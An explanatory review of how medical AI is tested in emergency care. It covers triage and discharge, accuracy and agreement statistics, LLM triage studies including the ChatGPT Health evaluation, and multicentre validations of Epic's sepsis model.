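# Testing medical AI in real hospitals and clinics: multicentre studies and pilots in triage and discharge

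## Triage, discharge and what a validation study measures

Medical AI is software that learns from data to help with clinical work, for example by estimating a patient's risk or drafting a document. Developers usually test it first on written cases or past patients' records. Neither test involves a patient waiting for care or a clinician deciding whether to follow the output. Hospitals and clinics therefore also need studies under working conditions, which range from small, closely watched pilots to randomised trials across many sites.

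Much of this work concerns triage and discharge in the emergency department. Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency on arrival, and discharge covers both the decision that a patient can leave and the written handover. Live evidence is still scarce here. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers on language-processing software for emergency care. Of these, 24 relied on old records and 21 on simulated or synthetic data. Only one study collected its data alongside live care, and none reported use within an emergency department's workflow. That survey leans towards computer science. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) searched medical databases for implementation studies and found somewhat more live evidence. Of the 20 studies that evaluated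 a tool, 8 did so live or prospectively. None of them tested a generative large language model (LLM), which reads and writes free text, though the search ended in February 2025.

### From the front door to the discharge summary

A patient who walks into an emergency department usually meets a triage nurse first. The nurse asks about the complaint, looks at how ill the patient seems, measures vital signs where there is time and assigns a level of urgency. In the United States 94% of departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points, which the nurse takes in order:

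- A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
- B. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- C. How many types of resource will the patient need? Several means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, while a blood test plus an X-ray counts as two.
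- D. Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a heart rate above 100 or an oxygen saturation below 92% prompts the nurse to consider a more urgent level.

Someone with a twisted ankle who needs an X-ray and crutches is level 4, because the X-ray counts as a resource and the crutches do not. The level describes the patient's risk on arrival, not where they will end up. A person unconscious from low blood sugar is level 1 but may go home the same day. An AI model that predicts hospital admission therefore estimates something different from what the triage nurse assesses.

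After triage the patient waits or goes straight to a treatment area. A doctor takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests, starts treatment and then decides whether to admit the patient, transfer them or send them home. Emergency staff call this decision the disposition. In many departments all of this has to happen within about four hours. Patients who go home leave with instructions. For those who stay, the ward team writes a discharge summary at the end of the admission to tell the next clinician what happened in hospital and what must be done next. The narrative part of the summary is called the hospital course.

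AI tools are now available for almost every step of this path. Symptom checkers advise people before they set out. At triage, models suggest a level or estimate the chance of admission or intensive care. During assessment, software reads scans and electrocardiograms or warns of sepsis, and "ambient scribes" turn the conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note. *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf, 2026) also describes forecasts of crowding and bed demand, and LLMs that draft discharge instructions. Saleem and colleagues describe an alert that interrupts discharge when a patient aged 65 or over has a high risk of falling, so that the clinician can refer the patient to a falls clinic. Many of these tools are clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a recommendation or warning about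 a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician.

Research attention does not match this spread. Of the 46 papers in the survey by Srirag and colleagues, 35 dealt with diagnosis and assessment, 5 with triage and 6 with disposition. Use is also running ahead of testing. In a survey of 658 US emergency physicians, reported by Medical Dialogues in *Current Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools by Emergency Physicians*, 61% used at least some AI in practice, 22% used it for decision support and 18% for ambient documentation. The sample was not representative, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. An expert consensus paper, *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, also reports that most tools are still in research, pilot or validation phases while deployments accelerate.

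### Diagnostic accuracy

Researchers measure a tool's accuracy by comparing its output with a reference standard, the judgement or outcome they have decided to treat as correct. Suppose a triage tool flags each of 1,000 patients as urgent or not urgent.

| | Urgent by the reference standard | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool does not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
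| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. The tool is right about 890 of the 1,000 patients, an overall accuracy of 89%. A tool that never flagged anybody would score 90%, so overall accuracy alone is a poor guide when urgent illness is uncommon.

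The 20 patients whom the tool missed are undertriaged, meaning that they are ranked as less urgent than they are under the reference standard. The 90 false alarms are overtriaged. Undertriage can delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill, while overtriage takes staff and beds away from other patients. On a five-level scale, an error of even one level counts as undertriage or overtriage. The undertriage rate can look very different depending on the denominator, since the same 20 patients are 2% of all arrivals but 20% of the urgent ones.

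In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had an LLM, GPT-5.2, assign ESI levels to 10,030 recorded emergency visits. It matched the recorded level in 57.5% of cases, undertriaged 13.1% and overtriaged 29.5%. But of the patients nurses had put at level 1, it gave 67.1% a less urgent level, nearly always level 2. All 10,030 visits had ended in admission and only 43 patients were at level 4 or 5, so we can learn very little from these figures about whether the model could identify people who can safely stay at home.

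Many prediction models produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the score triggers a warning. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, 100 urgent and 900 non-urgent patients form 90,000 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 means that the urgent patient has the higher score in 76,500 of them.

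A model can have a respectable AUC and still miss most patients at its chosen cut-off. Saleem and colleagues list a model that predicts psychiatric admission from triage data, with an AUC of 0.717. At the cut-off its developers chose, specificity was 98% and sensitivity 11%, so the model missed about nine in ten of the patients whom the hospitals later admitted. The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is whether about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the predicted outcome. Tools are even harder to compare because only 8 of the 20 studies with a model to evaluate reported an AUC.

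Errors in the reference standard affect all of these numbers. For triage, the standard is usually the level that a nurse recorded, yet the Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which the level assigned was right only 59% of the time, and others that found undertriage of older patients. A model that agreed perfectly with such records would reproduce their errors. Heerschap and colleagues also point out that the nurses could see the patient and had vital signs, while the LLM had neither, so a disagreement is not necessarily the model's mistake. They considered using intensive care or death as the standard but decided against it. A patient with a heart attack who gets prompt treatment may avoid both, even though the urgent triage level was correct.

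### Treatment appropriateness

Treatment rarely has a single right answer. Two doctors may choose different antibiotics and both follow the guideline. A correct diagnosis may also be paired with a dangerous dose. Researchers therefore ask independent clinicians to read each case and judge whether the plan fits the patient and local guidelines. These raters should not know whether the plan came from a doctor alone, a doctor with AI or the AI itself, because their opinion of AI can affect the score. This blinding takes some work, since the length and style of a text can reveal its source.

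Raters also disagree with each other, and a study has to report how often. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance alone. If two doctors each approve 90 of 100 treatment plans, and they both approve the same 84 and both reject the same 4, p_o is 0.88. By chance they would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 of the plans and both reject 0.1 × 0.1, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33, which is modest despite the 88% agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when almost every plan is acceptable, so it is best to report both kappa and the observed agreement. For graded scales, a weighted version of kappa penalises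 near misses less.

The study by Heerschap and colleagues illustrates the problem, though its raters judged triage output and not treatment. Two critical care doctors scored 40 cases on 13 six-point scales. For the GPT-5.2 tool, their scores were identical 67.9% of the time and within one point of each other 98.5% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the average score was 5.75 out of 6, and raters who give mostly fives and sixes will be within a point of each other on almost any case. The doctors also knew which tool had produced which text. Where their scores differed by three points or more, they agreed on a consensus score, a common way to handle serious disagreement.

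### Workflow

A tool can be accurate and still make a department slower. The usual workflow measures are:

- waiting time, commonly from arrival to the first assessment by a doctor;
- length of stay, from arrival to departure, sometimes with a separate count of the hours that admitted patients spend waiting for a ward bed;
- time spent writing notes and summaries;
- uptake, the share of eligible cases in which clinicians actually use the tool;
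- alert burden, meaning how many warnings staff receive, how many are false and how long they take to deal with.

Electronic records make some of this easy to collect. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues at Stanford used the record system's audit logs to compare writing time in emergency encounters with and without an ambient scribe. Such comparisons need careful interpretation, because doctors who choose when to switch a scribe on may do so for simpler conversations. Those notes would take less time to write anyway, so the scribe would seem to save more time than it does.

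Alert burden follows from the accuracy figures. In a department with 200 arrivals a day, the invented tool above would raise 34 flags, 18 of them false, so its positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) is only 47% despite a specificity of 90%. In one hospital study that Saleem and colleagues summarise, predictive text cut the share of imaging orders left unscored by the decision-support software from 81% to 45%, but also added 24 seconds of alert time.

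### What clinicians do and what happens to patients

Most workflow figures are process measures. They record what clinicians and departments do, such as how soon a doctor gives antibiotics or how many scans a team orders. Patient outcomes record what happens to patients, such as death, complications, readmission or the ability to live independently. Length of stay is harder to classify because patients experience it too. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, class it as a process measure unless it is tied to a clinical event.

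Their census covers every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a linked registered trial. The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of these trials, a process measure in 3 and a patient outcome in 3. The census found registrations through links in the agency's device summaries, so it may have missed trials that hospitals later ran independently, but these are unlikely to close a gap this large.

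An accurate model improves health only if a clinician sees its output in time and acts differently because of it, and if that change helps the patient. An accurate sepsis warning doesn't help if the doctor has already started antibiotics. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, note that a model can lose its clinical benefit while keeping its technical performance, for instance when clinicians change their routines and alerts no longer lead to action.

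### The sequence of study types

Different designs test different links in that chain.

| Study type | Can the output affect care? | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | No | Does the output match the reference standard on past cases? |
| External validation | Usually not | Does accuracy hold in places that supplied no training data? |
| Silent trial | No | Does the tool work on live data at this site, and in time to be useful? |
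| Pilot | Yes | Do clinicians use it, and what goes wrong when they do? |
| Before-and-after comparison | Yes | Did care change once the tool arrived? |
| Randomised trial | Yes | Did the tool cause the change? |
| Monitoring | Yes | Do accuracy and benefit last? |

Developers do not always follow this order, and some tools skip several stages. Randomised trials may assign individual patients or whole clusters, such as all the patients of one clinician. Fosset and colleagues match several stages to reporting guidelines: TRIPOD+AI for building and validating prediction models, DECIDE-AI for pilots and CONSORT-AI for completed trials. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* says silent trials have no formal guidance of their own yet, although *STEP* (2026), a paper on silent trials in pathology, cites a count of 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries.

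For medicine as a whole, the later rows do have entries. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 8,532 registered trials of clinical AI. But almost none of them prospectively test generative systems, which now draft notes and discharge summaries.

### Multicentre is not the same as external

A validation study is multicentre if it takes place at several sites, and external if its test patients come from a different setting than the training data. A model trained on pooled records from ten hospitals and tested on other patients from the same ten has had a multicentre validation but not an external one. If a model is trained in one city and tested at a single hospital in another, the validation is external but has only one centre.

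The literature uses the term "external validation" more loosely than this. The paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also counts a test on later patients at the original hospital as external, calling it temporal validation. Such a test is useful for checking whether a model's performance declines over time, but a hospital considering a model from elsewhere needs the stricter kind of external validation, in which the test sites supplied no training data.

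Saleem and colleagues found external validation in only 16% of the studies they reviewed, and even that share seems too high by the stricter definition. One study they single out for praise tested a model for severe COVID-19 at 12 hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.87 on patients from a later period and 0.85 in real time. All 12 hospitals belonged to one health system, and the model's data came from those hospitals. The result is good evidence that the model worked across that system, but much weaker evidence that it would work at a hospital with different patients and record-keeping.

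Researchers with data from many hospitals can get closer to an external test without permanently setting any site aside. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend internal-external cross-validation, in which the team trains the model on all hospitals but one, tests it on the hospital left out, and repeats this for every hospital. The final model uses all the data, and the spread of the results shows how much performance varies between sites. But the method covers only the kinds of setting in the dataset, as *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* cautions. Cross-validation across ten university hospitals, for example, does not test the model in a rural clinic.

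## Tests on written cases and stored emergency records

In a retrospective triage test, researchers give a model information about patients whose triage is already over and compare its answers with a reference standard. No patient is waiting, so researchers can try many models on the same cases. Some tests use vignettes, which are short cases clinicians write for the purpose, and others use stored records of real visits. Early tests of ChatGPT were small. The review *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* lists one from 2023 with 50 cases and one from 2024 with 30. By 2026 researchers were running LLMs on tens of thousands of records, yet agreement with the reference standard still ranged from poor to about the level found between two experienced nurses. Much of that variation comes from how researchers build the tests.

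### How researchers build a test

The main choices in these tests are which visits to include, what text to give the model, how to word the question in the prompt and what counts as the right answer. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, made these choices unusually carefully. They drew 20 visits from one random day in each month of 2023 at Princess Margaret Hospital in Hong Kong, then dropped four with faulty case numbers, leaving 236. From each record they kept only what the triage nurse had entered: the complaint, the patient's condition on arrival, vital signs and relevant medical history. Two senior nurses read this same information without knowing the original triage level, and each assigned a level from 1 to 5. A third nurse settled disagreements.

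For a five-level scale, most researchers report a weighted kappa with quadratic weights:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / 16

O_ij is the share of patients whom the reference standard puts at level i and the model at level j. E_ij is the share expected by chance, given how often the standard and the model use each level. An error of one level has a weight of 1/16, and an error of four levels has a weight of 1. A model can therefore often be wrong by one level and still have a high kappa. In the Hong Kong test, the plain LLM had a weighted kappa of 0.80, although it matched the nurses' consensus exactly in 54% of cases.

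### Notes written after triage

Triage happens soon after arrival, before the doctor writes a note. Suppose a triage nurse writes "chest pain since this morning" and records a normal heart rate. Two hours later, the doctor writes that the pain was sudden and tearing, that it went through to the back, and that the pulse is weaker in one arm. These are signs of a tear in the aorta. A model given the doctor's note can easily rank this patient as urgent, but the nurse didn't have that note at triage. This problem is called information leakage, which means that the test input contains information that would not exist yet when the tool is needed. Deleting the final diagnosis doesn't fully solve it, because the doctor's questions and choice of details already reflect what the doctor suspects.

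The largest paediatric test, *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), used 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in Northern California. Narang, Addo and colleagues took the first emergency clinician's note from each visit and kept only the complaint, the history of the illness, the review of symptoms and the triage vital signs. They acknowledge that the clinician wrote this history after triage. Their approach followed an earlier study of adults, which Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) had already criticised for the same reason in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*. The later information probably makes the model look better than it would at triage. But some children get better or worse between triage and the note, which would add disagreements.

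Missing values in a record can also leak information. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, used Greek records in which vital signs were missing mainly for clearly minor complaints. A missing blood pressure therefore suggests that the triage doctor had already judged the patient not to be very ill.

### Four tests on emergency records

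Nedos and colleagues gave seven LLMs the records of 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Each model received the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where staff had recorded them. The reference standard was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned at the time. DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 agreed most closely with the physicians, with weighted kappas of 0.467 and 0.465. The results section gives Claude Sonnet 4 a kappa of 0.402, but the abstract gives it the same figure as DeepSeek. GPT-5 scored 0.258 in its "Thinking" mode and 0.176 in its "Instant" mode. All seven models overtriaged on average. The researchers excluded answers in an invalid format, which were 2.1% to 9.6% of cases depending on the model, although those patients would still need a triage level in live use.

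A German study, *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, covered all 16,107 adults who walked into one academic emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The models' agreement with the nurses' ESI levels ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that took the model through the triage steps in order reached 0.75. The models did much worse at deciding whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or in the urgent care practice next to it, with kappa below 0.30 for all of them. This matters because sending patients to urgent care is what would relieve a crowded department.

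The best result came from a Hong Kong system that Wong and Wong built around the LLM DeepSeek-V3. It retrieves relevant sections of the local triage guidelines, then looks up similar patients among 3,000 earlier triage records, and uses both to choose a triage level. Its weighted kappa was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt alone and 0.89 between the human raters. With the five levels merged into three bands, retrieval cut overtriage from 28.8% to 12.7%, and undertriage stayed below 2%. However, the 3,000 records came from the same hospital as the test patients. Another hospital would have to build its own collection, and nobody knows yet whether it would gain as much.

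Narang and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini which of two children was more urgent, so guessing would be right half the time. The model was right in 73% of pairs. It did best when one child was at triage level 1 and the other at level 5 (96%) and worst when they were at levels 1 and 2 (61%). It also tended to judge younger children as more urgent. When the sicker child was an infant and the other an adolescent, it was right 89% of the time, but only 52% when the adolescent was sicker. Nurses show a similar bias, so the model's bias may be larger than a comparison with their triage levels suggests.

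### The ChatGPT Health study and its critics

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that gives health guidance, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on written cases within days, as they report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one with examination findings and test results. They then varied four details, such as the patient's race or a relative's comment about the symptoms, to make 16 variants of each version and 960 prompts in all. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and three physicians had set the correct level beforehand.

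ChatGPT Health undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%, each time by advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also overtriaged in 65% of the answers for people who could safely stay at home, although it sent none of them to an emergency department. The 64 emergency answers covered only two conditions, and the headline figure of 52% mostly reflects one asthma case, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other 5 involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool did not undertriage in any of 128 further answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection.

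Another finding has drawn less dispute. The tool is supposed to show people with suicidal thoughts a banner with a crisis line, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 such vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers, but in none after the researchers added normal test results to the same vignette.

In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers objected that the 960 prompts were not 960 separate tests, since most of the variations barely changed the answers. Reviewers also thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would type. The researchers replied that real patients give less complete information, so the true error rate is probably no lower. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company keeps updating the model.

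Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about prompts. They ran one reference version of each of the 60 vignettes through six newer models and changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both. They did not test ChatGPT Health.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
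|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Every undertriaged free-text answer fell into the 24-to-48-hour category. In the ketoacidosis and asthma cases with symptoms only, the models' typical advice was to be seen that day. For ketoacidosis, it also included going to the emergency department if a ketone or glucose test came back high. A judge who has to reduce such advice to one letter will choose C, although a patient who follows it may well end up in the right place. About 60% of all free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and a test with a single message cannot measure what happens after that.

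This reply weakens the 52% figure, but most of the models still failed to send the symptom-only asthma patient to the emergency department in any format. A clinician who reviewed the answers doubted that this patient was an emergency, so the case remains a dispute about the reference standard. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation restores triage performance. Their larger test found the opposite for free-text answers.

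### An LLM and two doctors read the same records

The best-known comparison with doctors, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), tested diagnosis using the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced internal medicine physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: triage, the first assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission. They used only the records available at each point (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

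At triage, o1's list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors. At admission, o1 reached 82% and the doctors 79% and 70%. Among the 76 patients, o1 was ahead of the better doctor by nine at triage and two at admission. The raters gave identical scores only 54% of the time (kappa 0.51).

The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published version dropped "superhuman". In comments to the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield called the use of real emergency data a step forward but noted that all 76 patients came from one elite hospital. The doctors in the comparison were also not emergency specialists, and they read about the patients without being able to see or question them. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge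 that emergency decisions often centre on triage, disposition and immediate treatment rather than diagnosis.

They also tested treatment decisions on five written cases, scored against an expert checklist. The median score was 89% for an early version of o1, 41% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the physician blogger allenlimd argues that such checklists reward long answers that mention everything. This is a fair criticism of the 89% score, since a busy doctor writes down less than an LLM. It applies less to the emergency cases, where everyone could list at most five diagnoses.

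### Why the scores differ so much

Differences in prompts explain part of the spread in scores, though no single technique always helps. The best score in the German study came from step-by-step instructions. Lee, Shang and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered weighted kappa on one set of American records from 0.56 to 0.39, while showing the model 40 similar past patients raised it to 0.65. Nedos and colleagues used one fixed prompt that asked for the ESI level, the right clinic in Greek capital letters and whether the patient needed admission, all formatted for Excel. This prompt may partly explain GPT-5's low scores in that study.

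Results also depend on the case mix. Lee, Shang and colleagues ran the same simple prompt on three data sets, and weighted kappa was 0.92 on textbook cases, 0.60 on Korean records with expert labels and 0.56 on the American records with nurses' labels. The textbook cases are fuller and were written to have a clear answer. In real departments, most patients are in the middle of the scale, where levels are hardest to tell apart. In the paediatric test, half of the pairs consisted of a level 3 child and a level 4 child, and without them accuracy would have been 78%.

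An uneven case mix can also make a weak result look good. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on transcripts of 1,057 real triage conversations from three Korean hospitals. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, separated urgent from non-urgent patients with 73.8% accuracy. But 72% of the patients were urgent, so a tool that labelled every patient urgent would have scored almost as well.

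Model generation made a large difference in the same study, where the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 26.9%. On 70 published diagnostic cases, Brodeur and colleagues found an exact or very close diagnosis in 89% of answers from the early o1 and 73% from GPT-4. Progress on triage is harder to see. ChatGPT Health, which ran on GPT-5-mini according to the study's supplement, gave an acceptable answer for 80.0% of the 60 reference vignettes. The six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 81.8% with the same prompt. Disputed labels may be lowering the scores of all these models.

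Tests of later models are only starting to appear. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level in 77% of answers to respiratory scenarios and undertriaged 5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched it in 71% and Grok 4.1 in 63%. In high-risk scenarios, undertriage rose to 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 and 22% for Grok. None of the studies here includes the strongest models available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a hospital could buy now, though their lessons about test design will stay useful for longer.

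### Repeated questions and stated confidence

An LLM can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each next word with some randomness. In the German study, repeated runs varied substantially in 23% of the cases tested, which could change a patient's place in the queue. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 vignettes 20 times each. On average, the prompt-only version of their tool gave its most common triage level in 85% of runs. A second version with added rules gave the same level every time, but on the 10,030 recorded visits it matched the nurses' level less often (42.8%, against 57.5% for the prompt-only version) and undertriaged more than twice as many patients.

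The German researchers also asked the models to state their confidence in each answer. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. This average, called the expected calibration error, ranged from 0.099 to 0.355. A model that always states 90% confidence but is right 55% of the time has an error of 0.35. Most of the models were overconfident, so a rule such as "ask a nurse whenever the model reports low confidence" would miss many of the mistakes.

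### The nurse's level or the patient's outcome

Most of these tests treat the triage level in the record as correct, but its accuracy seems to vary a great deal. Lee, Jung and colleagues had emergency physicians review 50 of the nurses' decisions. The physicians agreed with 46 and found that the nurses had undertriaged in the other four. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, which used physicians' ESI levels as the reference standard, nurses were right for only 53% of children, ChatGPT 4o for 76% and Grok 3 for 47%. If the study had used the nurses' levels instead, a tool that always agreed with the physicians would have scored 53%.

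Later outcomes such as admission, intensive care and death avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion at triage. But admission also depends on free beds, local habits and whether someone can look after the patient at home. Narang and colleagues found that the nurses' levels picked out the admitted child in 91% of pairs and the LLM in 85%, while the LLM did at least as well as the nurses for length of intensive care and death within 30 days. The comparison favours the nurses because the researchers only paired children with different ESI levels. In a real waiting room, many children share a level, so it can't be used to decide which of them should go first.

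Intensive care and death are closer to true severity, but they are rare, and only 217 of the 114,052 pairs could be scored on death. Some deaths also have little to do with urgency, as when a patient with terminal cancer comes in with a minor injury and dies three weeks later. Good triage can also prevent both outcomes. In Hong Kong, Wong and Wong followed up 226 patients, of whom 130 had a serious course. Their system had flagged 124 of the 130, and the original nurses had flagged 117. However, only the nurses' decisions had affected how soon these patients were treated.

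The choice of standard can change which model scores best. In Thessaloniki, DeepSeek agreed best with the doctors' triage levels, but Claude Sonnet 4 was clearly better at predicting admission, with a kappa of 0.46 against 0.37. For testing triage, the most convincing standard is a panel of experienced staff who read only what the triage nurse could have known. Panels take a lot of senior staff time, which is why the Hong Kong test has 236 patients and the Thessaloniki test has 39,375.

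## How the same model performs at different hospitals

Triage tests on one hospital's records, like those in Hong Kong and Thessaloniki, are weak evidence of how the same software would perform at another. The best evidence on how performance varies between hospitals comes from models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Patients with sepsis need antibiotics quickly, but early sepsis can look like many milder illnesses. The software therefore recalculates each patient's risk from the electronic record, often every 15 minutes, and flags anyone above a cut-off for urgent attention. Hundreds of US hospitals run the same sepsis model, so researchers have compared its accuracy across sites.

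### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it on more than 400,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it properly.

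Researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test in 2021. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's health system, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but identified only 33% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flags were correct. Many of the correct flags were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

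Epic replied that Michigan had set a low cut-off, which produces more false alarms. It also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The cut-off is a weak explanation because the AUC doesn't depend on one, and a higher cut-off would have caught even fewer than 33% of cases. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives a better explanation for the gap. The researchers accept Epic's analysis but object to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Hospitals use these codes differently, and the codes don't show when sepsis began.

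The timing of the predictions was also a problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 hospitalised adults in which the model looked accurate on predictions made after tests or treatment for sepsis had begun. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a rising score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis. When the researchers kept only the predictions made before treatment, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

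To find out whether Michigan was unusual, researchers from Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) and Washington University tested the model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

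The figures for each hospital fit this only loosely. The AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the least sepsis (4.0% and 4.8%). But the AUC was only 0.60 at a hospital with 6.5% and 0.70 at another with 8.2%. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three factors, which probably tend to occur together.

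### The newer version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

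In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had fine-tuned the new version of the model and switched it on. To compare sites, they found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
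| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites when both were tested on the same patients. The old version's AUC on those patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score doesn't mean the same thing at every site. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and if Emory used 14, it would get many more alerts.

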